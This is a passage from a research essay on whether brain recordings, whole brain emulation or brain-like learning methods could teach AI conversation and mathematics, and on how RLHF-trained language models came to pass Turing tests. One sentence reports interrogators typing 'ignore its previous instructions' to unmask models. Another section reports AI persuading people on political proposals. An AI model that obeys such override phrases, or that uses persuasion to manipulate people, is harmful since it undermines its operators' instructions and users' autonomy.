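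For most tasks, the researchers attached a simple classifier to each layer of the model and averaged the scores across layers. These averages measure how easily a simple program can extract the information from the model as a whole. A developer who cared only about performance would use the best layer or retrain the whole model, so the gain in a finished product might differ.

The experiment is especially useful because of its control models. For Wav2vec2.0, the full set of comparisons was:

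| What the model trained on | Result on practical tasks |
|---|---|
| Audio with matching brain recordings | Better than the original on nearly all tasks |
| Audio with shuffled brain recordings | Generally worse than the original |
| The same audio alone | About the same as the original |
| Activity of a larger speech model | As good as the original or better, but usually behind brain-tuning |
| Activity of Llama 2, a text-based language model | Slightly better than brain-tuning on two tasks |

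The audio-only copy shows that the recordings contributed more than the stories did. But Wav2vec2.0 had already trained on about 960 hours of audio, and we would not expect another 6.4 hours, an increase of less than 0.7 per cent, to make much difference. The comparison does not show whether a few thousand more hours of audio, which would still be far cheaper than brain scans, could match brain-tuning.

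Model size gives another rough measure of the gain. The brain-tuned HuBERT, with 90 million weights, performed almost as well as an ordinary HuBERT with 320 million. For a developer who can run a model three and a half times larger, the recordings save computing power but do not provide a new ability.

The Llama 2 result is more awkward for supporters of brain data. Llama 2 learned from text, not brain recordings, yet training a model on its internal activity worked at least as well as brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most. Those tasks were identifying the speech sounds in a clip and telling which of three sets of test sentences a recording belonged to. Moussa and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that brain-tuning improves a model's grasp of meaning, since text models contain rich information about meaning. The results could equally be a reason to use a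 text model instead of brain recordings. Also, neither task obviously requires understanding what a speaker is trying to convey.

### Language models and reasoning

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) took the opposite approach and removed whatever a language model had in common with the brain. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, along with fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from The Moth Radio Hour.

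Their loss was

L = 0.1·L_lm + 10·L_brain,

where L_lm is the ordinary language-modelling loss and L_brain measures how badly the model predicts the recordings. To create a "misaligned" model, they reversed the correction that the brain term sends back into the network. A small predictor kept getting better at finding brain-related information in the network, and the network kept changing in ways that removed it. Meanwhile, the language term kept the model good at predicting words. A control model went through the same procedure with shuffled recordings, which gave it no consistent brain-related information to remove. Merlin and Toneva also trained a brain-tuned model, without the reversal.

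They then ran more than 200 small tests of grammar and meaning, using a simple classifier to try to detect some property of a sentence from the model's internal activity. The misaligned models did worse than the controls overall, though the effect was weak with GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other. The brain-tuned models beat the controls in all six combinations of model and recordings, and had a significant overall advantage over the original models in four. All these results count how often one model significantly beat another and do not measure the size of the difference.

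Merlin and Toneva conclude that resembling the brain is important for linguistic competence. That may well be true, but it does not mean that a model needs brain recordings to acquire the resemblance. The brain's language regions respond to grammar and meaning, so a network stripped of everything that helps predict their activity should lose information about both. All three models had originally learned that information from text.

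The brain-tuning result is more relevant to whether recordings add anything, but it lacks a crucial comparison. The original models had not trained on the stories. The control models had, but the reversed training may have damaged them even with shuffled recordings. A copy trained on the same stories with only the language term would have separated the effect of the recordings from the effect of the text.

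Averaged over all six combinations in this 2026 experiment, the brain-tuned models did significantly better than the controls on tests of grammar and meaning, but not on those labelled "reasoning". The reasoning tests covered tasks such as detecting whether a sentence contains a negation or comparing ages. None of the tests involved holding a conversation or working through a mathematical problem.

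Recordings of individual neurons might make better training data than fMRI, which blurs many neurons together. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* briefly describes a 2025 experiment with recordings of single human neurons, most likely the one known as Brain2Model Transfer. The researchers trained a network with a contrastive objective, which pulls the network's activity towards the matching brain activity and away from non-matching activity. The network then learned to make memory-based decisions better. But a computer can often generate unlimited simple decision tasks, so a developer could train the network for longer instead.

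Some researchers want to use brain data for reasons other than improving a model's skill. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommended fine-tuning language models on fMRI data. Merlin and Toneva cite it for the idea that brain-like models may be safer and more trustworthy, but they tested neither safety nor trustworthiness. There is a little evidence from vision research. In a 2022 experiment, training an image classifier to match monkeys' visual responses improved its accuracy and made it harder to fool with slightly altered pictures, though resisting such pictures is only a small part of safety.

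### How much brain data there is

The experiments on language used at most a few hours of recordings from each person. Much larger collections now exist, including one from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company announced on 1 October 2026 that people in its clinical trials had streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data in two years. The first participant accounted for more than 9,000 of those hours.

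To compare this with text, suppose each of those hours had come with speech at 150 words a minute. One hour would contain 9,000 words, and the whole collection 450 million. A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 0.75 words per token, that is 11.25 trillion words, or 25,000 times as many.

In practice the gap is wider, because most of Neuralink's recordings have little to do with language. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* explains that a surgical robot places the electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Participants move a cursor or operate design software by imagining movements, so the data mostly records intended movements. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) adds that much of the data lacked detailed labels.

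Neuralink has used the unlabelled data to train networks that turn noisy brain signals, which drift from day to day, into a more stable form that a cursor-control program can use. Some participants now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of about ten minutes a day. One participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, a measure that combines the speed and accuracy of selecting targets. The company's earlier record was 10.39. As Chip.pl points out, these figures come from Neuralink itself. They show that large amounts of neural data help a computer read a brain, but they are not evidence that the data can teach an AI to do what the brain does.

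Other collections are closer to language but smaller, such as Conduit's 10,000 hours of recordings for turning thoughts into text. Precision Neuroscience (2026), another implant company, has more than 180 hours of recordings from 70 patients, some of them from speech and language regions. The same assumption of constant speech gives the following totals:

| Collection | Hours of recording | Words, if all of it were speech | Size of the text corpus by comparison |
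|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 50,000 | 450 million | 25,000 times larger |
| Conduit | 10,000 | 90 million | 125,000 times larger |
| Precision Neuroscience | 180 | 1.6 million | 7 million times larger |
| Podcast stories used for brain-tuning | 51 | 58,000 | About 200 million times larger |

The last row has so few words for its hours because all eight listeners heard the same 6.4 hours of stories. Repetition helps researchers separate the brain's response from noise, but it adds no new text.

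Vision research has a similar shortage of brain recordings. The Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs, is large for neuroscience. But *Brainformer* describes it as relatively small compared with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, because brain recordings take much time and human effort.

Matching the text corpus word for word would take 1.25 billion hours of recording. A million people wearing a device for 16 hours a day could produce that in about eleven weeks, provided they heard speech the whole time. Nobody could collect that much with surgery or hospital scanners. It is conceivable with cheap headsets, but their scalp electrodes pick up a blurred signal, so the recordings would be among the least informative.

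### What an hour of recording may be worth

Counting words may understate how much information brain data contains, since researchers record brains to learn something that the words leave out. In the podcast experiment, the scanner took about 1,800 images an hour, each with between 30,000 and 50,000 usable values. That is at least 54 million numbers an hour, or about 6,000 for every word at the assumed rate of speech. Many of these numbers are redundant, because nearby parts of the brain often respond alike and blood flow changes slowly. Even so, a model could learn far more about each sentence from them than from the next word.

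To make up for the 25,000-fold difference, a model would have to learn as much from each hour of Neuralink-sized data as from 225 million words of text. None of the experiments suggests anything close to that. But few supporters want to replace text altogether. Brain-tuning starts with a model that has already learned from ordinary data, so the recordings only have to improve it more than anything else the developer could buy with the same money. The speech experiment shows that a few hours of recordings can have a measurable effect.

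So far, more recordings have produced larger gains in predicting brain activity. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) tuned language models on up to 100 stories per person. (ECoG, or electrocorticography, records from electrodes on the surface of the brain.) Predictions of a person's fMRI responses kept improving as the number of stories grew, and the tuned models improved faster than the original.

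Combining recordings from different people also helps. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), a model tuned on several people needed about one-fifth as much data from a new person as the original model did to reach the same accuracy. A model tuned on one person needed about two-fifths. *RABBiT* (2026) also uses brain-tuning to predict a person's responses to speech with few or no recordings from that person. According to The News International, Neuralink transferred a model from one participant with an implant to another, kept 99 per cent of the weights fixed, and still did better than the second participant's existing decoder. If such transfer works widely, researchers can build a large collection from many short sessions instead of recording a few people for years.

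All these studies measure how well a model predicts or reads brain activity, and a model could improve at that without becoming more useful. Moussa and colleagues did test practical tasks, and found that the gain from brain-tuning shrank with fewer recordings, which suggests that collecting more would help. But the gain also shrank when they used a larger speech model with the same recordings.

If that second trend continued, it would be a serious problem for brain imitation, because the leading language models are far larger than any model in these experiments. The trend resembles what Fong and colleagues saw in vision, where the recordings added less to the better features, and it fits the linear model by Lewis and colleagues, in which brain data loses its value once ordinary examples are plentiful. Merlin and Toneva's results are a partial exception. Llama, the largest of their three models,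 improved on its original version with both sets of recordings, while BERT and GPT-2 improved clearly with only one. But without a copy of Llama trained on the text alone, we can't tell how much of its improvement came from the brain data.

The recordings used so far also come from the wrong situations to test whether brain data can teach social skill. People lay in a scanner and read or listened to a story alone. They did not have to answer anyone, notice that a listener was bored or decide whether to admit a mistake. A model trained on their brain activity might learn something about how people understand language, but the data contained no conversation for it to imitate.

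## Could a copied brain or a brain-like learning method get there first?

The experiments so far have used brain recordings only to supplement ordinary training data. Two versions of the brain route are more ambitious and would replace most of that data. One is whole brain emulation, which would copy an entire brain, including everything it had learned, into a computer. The other is to discover how brains learn and build a machine that learns the same way from its own experience.

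There is a fairly clear plan for emulating a human brain, but the available estimates put it in the 2040s or later. A brain-like learning method could arrive sooner, but its supporters don't yet have a working example, so they have to argue from the human brain and from the weaknesses of current AI.

### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into stages. Researchers would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software would line up the pictures, trace each neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The next stage would be to identify each cell's type and estimate the numbers needed to simulate it, such as how much input makes it fire. Finally, a computer would simulate all the neurons together, connected to a simulated body in a simulated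 environment.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add a stage before these: recording neurons in living animals, which researchers need both to set the model's numbers and to check the finished model. To show how an emulation would differ from an imitation, they describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

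Combining their survey with figures from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a rough picture of progress:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in ten animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About one million |
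| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from patients |

Wiring maps are getting cheaper. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. The most laborious step is proofreading, in which people fix software errors that split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Proofreading a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours. According to Schons, Google's AI tool PATHFINDER reduces this work about eightyfold. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. The price would still have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human map to cost $1 billion.

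Recording a brain's activity is harder than photographing its structure because the brain has to be alive and survive the measurement, while dead tissue can be photographed over years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of large brains to remain very incomplete for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer how most human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do.

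Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, or 120 times as long as in a real brain. But they had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The run showed that a computer can handle that many simple units, but it gave no reason to think the units would behave like a brain.

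### What the fly map leaves out

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so programmers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

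Within two weeks, people had posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing Doom, working in Minecraft and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The creator of one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber acknowledged that it was overtrained on a single track and could not play others. That demonstration also made little use of what the fly saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible program on top of the map or used backpropagation through the map itself. Many networks could learn to play a game with enough of this training, so these demonstrations provide little evidence about flies.

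The usual way to turn a map into a simulation shows what is missing. In the simplest common model, the voltage Vᵢ of neuron i follows

τ·dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + g·Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t),

and the neuron fires when Vᵢ reaches a threshold θ. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and sⱼ(t) stands for the signals arriving from neuron j. V₀ is the neuron's resting voltage, τ sets how quickly it returns to rest, and g converts a number of synapses into a change in voltage.

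The map supplies A and little else. Suppose a signal arrives through ten synapses and each raises the voltage by one millivolt. A neuron with a threshold seven millivolts above rest will fire, but one with a threshold fifteen millivolts above rest will not, even with identical wiring. Synapses in a real fly also vary in strength and delay.

Philip Shiu and colleagues tried the simplest solution in 2024, using an earlier map of a female fly. They gave every neuron the same resting voltage, threshold and timing, and found one value of g for the whole brain by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the simulated brain and set off a feeding response, and the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that a fly's wiring determines some of its behaviour. But as Schons points out, most of the simulated brain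 was silent during the test, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. Flies are also a favourable case because, as Mineault notes, their brains are very alike from fly to fly, while learning shapes much more of how a mammal's cortex works.

A wiring diagram alone may not explain how even a tiny circuit behaves. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes cites a group of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that produces a simple rhythm. Researchers have mapped its wiring but still cannot fully explain the rhythm, and the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Byrnes took the example from a book and had not checked the original research. An emulation needs only the right numbers, not an explanation, but if those numbers vary from animal to animal, researchers cannot measure them once and reuse them.

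A copy that behaved correctly would still need to change as the brain does. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates the rules that govern a neuron's response over milliseconds from those that alter its connections over hours and days. The fast rules are well understood. The slow ones depend on chemistry that researchers cannot follow at individual synapses in an intact brain, because the methods that reveal enough detail destroy the tissue. Most simulations therefore keep the connections fixed. A person emulated this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories.

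### When an emulation might talk or do mathematics

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, and of a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion. If the small-animal emulation works, he thinks the first human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic and says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. The memo gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date and reports almost no overlap with AGI forecasts.

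These estimates agree partly because they share a source. Schons led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, the Allen Institute's article presents the project's report, and the memo relies mainly on that report. The memo's author also used the language model Claude extensively for the calculations. The memo's author accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry's might bring the date forward, but Schons doubts that AI would speed things up enough, because much of the work involves handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

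None of these forecasts covers whether conversation or mathematics would come first. In principle an emulation would bring both at once, since a faithful copy of a mathematician could chat and prove theorems. But the first copies are unlikely to be that good. Schons expects them to combine data from many people instead of preserving one person's memories and personality. A copy that resembled an average adult could hold a conversation but could not win an Olympiad medal.

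Fixed connections would also favour conversation, at least at the lowest threshold. A copy that stayed coherent for a few minutes might pass a five-minute test, but Olympiad contestants work for hours and have to remember what they have already tried. Slowness would favour mathematics. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, a five-minute chat would take ten hours, and the delay would show the interrogator that they were not talking to a person. The nine hours of an Olympiad would take 45 days, but that would not matter to someone who only wanted the proofs.

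Running an emulation would also cost far more than hiring a person, between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour by the memo's estimate. So even if emulation worked, it would be a strange way to obtain either skill unless the aim was to copy a particular person.

### One learning algorithm

A newborn baby can neither talk nor calculate. If most of what adults can do comes from learning, a machine with the right learning method could pick up both skills without anyone scanning an adult brain.

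Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasts two views of how much a brain has to learn. According to the "evolved modularity" view, the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolution designed for tasks such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell prefers the view that people learn all their important mental abilities. In his account, a universal learning machine begins with rough assumptions about which internal programs are likely to work, a measure of success, and a general method for improving itself. Evolution supplies the brain with these and a small set of simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest from experience.

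His best evidence comes from brains that receive unusual input. In a 2000 study, researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise handle vision.

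The size of the genome supports him to some extent. The human genome's roughly three billion letters could fit in 750 megabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that describing a brain's wiring would take about two petabytes, nearly three million times as much. Genes therefore cannot list the connections one by one. But 750 megabytes can still hold many instructions, so the comparison does not show that the learning method is simple or that little else is innate.

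Cannell also cites the success of deep learning, in which large networks learn with simple, general methods. If he is right about that, today's networks are already universal learners of a kind, and the brain-like method may not need a great discovery, though Byrnes draws a different conclusion.

### A simpler method still to be found

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and people have used it for farming, physics and software, none of which existed when it evolved. He infers that one learning method can master all of them. He guesses that a machine with this method could be trained to human level and run on a single gaming graphics card.

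Byrnes compares the brain-like learning method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by self-play, because it would start with no knowledge and build it up without imitating people. A language model repeats, with great skill, what people say in a given situation, while a person who does not understand a remark asks what it meant. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can also invent one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model that had never encountered grammar would not produce any.

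Byrnes addresses the obvious objection that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such a method by now. He replies that simple ideas sometimes take decades to find, but admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies. His other main premise, which he does not defend in the essay, is that language models will never reach superhuman general intelligence, even with further training on problems that a program can check. Someone who rejects this premise can accept everything he writes about the cortex and still expect language models to get there first.

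The brain is proof that a method exists, but it is little help in estimating how long the search will take. Byrnes has argued that the search is easier than it looks, because engineers need to know only what a circuit is for. The details of how the crustacean neurons produce a steady rhythm are baffling, yet he could produce one with a single line of code. This reasoning works well when a circuit's purpose is as clear as keeping time, but it is less reassuring for the cortex, because neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what its layers do.

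### What evolution may have supplied

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suspects that the brain's learning method matters less than what the brain is trying to learn. Pretraining uses a single loss function, but he suggested in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025) that evolution gave the brain many, which differ between regions and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would work like a curriculum.

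This raises a puzzle, because evolution could not have built in most of the things people care about. For example, a person may feel ashamed of misdescribing a famous scientist's theory on a podcast, even though no gene encodes anything about podcasts. Marblestone adopts an answer from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, and a "steering subsystem" of older regions with built-in reactions.

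Suppose the steering subsystem makes a person flinch at small, dark things that scuttle towards them. Let r be 1 when the person flinches and 0 otherwise, and let z be the activity of the learning subsystem a moment earlier. Another part of the brain learns a function p(z) that predicts the flinch, for example by reducing the error (p(z) − r)². Since z includes everything the person has learned, p soon responds to the word "spider" as well as to the sight of one. An inborn reaction to small moving things is now linked to a concept that isn't encoded in the genes. Similar predictors for friendliness or status could explain how people come to care about approval from colleagues they know only by email.

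If this theory is correct, Byrnes's simple learner would need a good set of innate rewards to develop anything like human social skill. Someone would have to write those rewards or find them in the brain. Marblestone wants detailed brain maps partly for this reason, so emulation research could help brain-like learning long before it produces an emulation. But he stressed that his view is a hunch and that nobody knows how the brain learns so much from so little.

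### Do brains need less data?

The brain's apparent efficiency is the main reason to look for a new method. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would have heard 73 million by the age of ten. A training corpus of 11.25 trillion words, the size assumed earlier for a large language model, is about 150,000 times larger.

This comparison may overstate the gap. A child also sees, touches and gets answers to questions, and begins with a brain that evolution has already prepared. A large language model learns far more than one child's language, including medicine, law and several programming languages. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, allows a fairer comparison by limiting language models to roughly as much text as a child might encounter. If models learn grammar well from that much text, learning grammar from little data does not require a new algorithm. They could still fall far short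 of a child in conversation, which also depends on knowing about the world and other people.

In one narrow field, conventional methods have already caught up with human data efficiency. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learner that achieved superhuman scores overall on the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows about two hours of play on each of a set of old video games. The improvement came from larger networks and several other design changes, without a new theory of the brain. Atari games are much simpler than language, but the result shows that poor data efficiency is not a permanent feature of deep learning.

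People's prior knowledge also affects the comparison. In a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, one commenter argued that even tests of abstract reasoning favour people, because the puzzles draw on their visual knowledge. People learn much less impressively when a problem makes such knowledge useless. Another commenter expected that whatever is still missing for human-like learning will need more computing power of some kind. If so, Byrnes's single graphics card may not be enough.

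Better data efficiency would also help less than expected with conversation and mathematics, because human text and machine-checked practice are already plentiful. It would matter more at the higher thresholds, where a companion has only a few months of one person's life to learn from and a mathematician entering a new field may find only a handful of papers.

### Has neuroscience helped AI enough to expect more?

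A brain-like method would presumably draw on neuroscience, so its prospects depend partly on how useful neuroscience has been to AI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) call neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and want more investment in research that joins the two fields. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lists specific contributions, the most convincing of which is Hubel and Wiesel's influence on image recognition.

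Its other examples are weaker. Neuroscientists discovered that dopamine cells signal the difference between expected and actual reward, and a standard method of reinforcement learning uses the same quantity. But the paper notes that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had worked out the method independently. The paper also links the attention mechanism in language models to the brain's need to focus on what is relevant, but such a broad similarity does not show that engineers got the idea from the brain.

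The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* goes further, arguing that engineers will usually find some other solution before neuroscientists have explained the brain's. Its reasons are that digital networks can easily use mathematical operations that are hard for biological ones, and that AI improves at the pace of computer hardware while neuroscience moves slowly. Byrnes can answer that he needs only the main principle, and that once someone finds it, the existing neuroscience literature will help fill in the details. But until then, a brain-like method has to compete with language models that thousands of engineers are already improving.

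### Which skill a brain-like learner would acquire first

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says AGI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050, but adds that nobody really knows. He expects hardly any time between conversation and mathematics, so he does not give them separate dates. He thinks a new method would attract little notice until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models cannot. From there, he thinks it would outdo people at nearly everything within two years, and possibly in less than a week.

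If progress were slower than that, the steering subsystem might determine which comes first. In a comment on his earlier post, Byrnes wrote that the machinery behind human social instincts will probably be harder to understand than the cortex, and that AGI does not require it. Engineers could then have a powerful general learner before they knew how to make it care about people. With a proof checker to supply the reward, such a machine could start on mathematics at once, but it would lack a child's reasons for wanting to talk. Byrnes also thinks a brain-like learner needs some built-in guidance, such as a signal that directs its attention to human speech. Without that guidance, this version of the brain route might well reach mathematics before conversation.

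## How did machines learn to hold a conversation?

The machines that people now talk to are language models. They aren't copies of brains, and they don't learn the way children do. Developers made them conversational by training them on human behaviour, which requires no brain recordings. The models first learned to predict what people write, then to imitate examples of good replies, and finally to produce the replies that people prefer.

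### Three stages of training

For a text of T words, the pretraining loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. Suppose the training data contains the message "My grandmother died last night" and the answer "I'm so sorry". If the model gives the three words of the answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their losses are 0.92, 0.69 and 0.11, an average of 0.57. A model that expected a cheerful answer would have a higher loss. To predict condolences well, a model has to learn when people offer them, although nobody has given it a rule.

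A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, but it is not yet good at conversation. If someone asks it a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions of the same kind, because web pages contain both patterns. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this by giving GPT-3 two further stages of training, which produced InstructGPT.

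In the second stage, contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 requests, and the model learned to predict those replies, using the same loss as in pretraining. The researchers made 16 passes through the examples. People liked the model's own replies better as training continued, even though after the first pass it got worse at predicting contractors' replies it had not seen.

The third stage used rankings. For each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor put between four and nine of the models' replies in order of preference. Nine replies give 36 pairs, so one ranking contains many comparisons. The researchers used these to train a reward model, a second network that reads a request x and a reply y and gives the reply a score, r(x, y). Its loss for each pair is

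−ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where y_w is the reply the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The language model then answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The objective was

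J = E[ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ·E[ log π(x′) ].

The first part is the formula that Donoso wanted to extend with a measure of brain activity. In the last term, x′ is a piece of pretraining text, so the model kept training on ordinary prediction while it learned from rewards. Without that training, its scores on standard language tests fell.

In this last step, reward models scored the answers in place of people, by predicting which ones a person would prefer. They correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the preferences of contractors whose rankings were not in their training data. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room for better predictions.

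Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. These ratings measured how well the model carried out requests, and only about 8 per cent of the requests used for rankings were for chat, so they are weak evidence about long conversations. Developers needed only about 40 contractors to write the examples and rank the responses.

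### Passing for human

Language models now pass the short Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Both tried to seem human, and the interrogator had to decide which one was. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the person answering questions.

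Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. They told some of the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background information such as recent news. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A machine's win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

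| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

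Which other machines pass depends on the standard. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 without a persona, which fits his prediction, even though the students could clearly tell the model from a person.

A typical conversation in these games contained only eight messages, which might not be enough to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a second experiment with 205 online workers, in which every game lasted a full 15 minutes, three times as long as before, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent, so interrogators still could not reliably tell either language model from a person.

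### What the persona changed

Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. It had the same knowledge with or without the persona, so the difference in results came from how it behaved.

The three stages of training may explain the results. Pretraining teaches a model to write like many kinds of people, including introverted young ones. The later stages reward it for replying like a helpful assistant, which is useful to customers but easy for an interrogator to recognise. A persona prompt would then bring back a way of writing the model had already learned. This explanation remains a guess, because Jones and Bergen did not compare their models with versions that had only been pretrained.

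The effect could also mean that the machines won with superficial tricks. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake or an informal phrase. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something that the interrogators expected a machine to know.

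Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot fully explain a win, because the interrogator compares the machine with a real person. To win more than half its games, a machine has to seem more human than the people it competes with. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the interrogators were simply gullible. But nobody told the human participants to play an introverted teenager. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions, so its lead over them may reflect what interrogators expect more than it reflects skill.

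The interrogators' questions also made imitation easier. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful for spotting the machine. Human writing is full of answers to them, so pretraining prepares a model best for these questions. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the machine.

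### Is it only mimicry?

Passing for human may show only that a machine can copy the surface of conversation. Jones and Bergen partly agree, suggesting that the test measures how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) notes that Turing described several versions of the imitation game, which suggests that he meant it to illustrate a larger argument, not to set a goal for engineers. Practical contests became common only in the 1990s.

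A better way to answer the objection is to measure what a conversation achieves.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

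The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The other human groups were ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising company.

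| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
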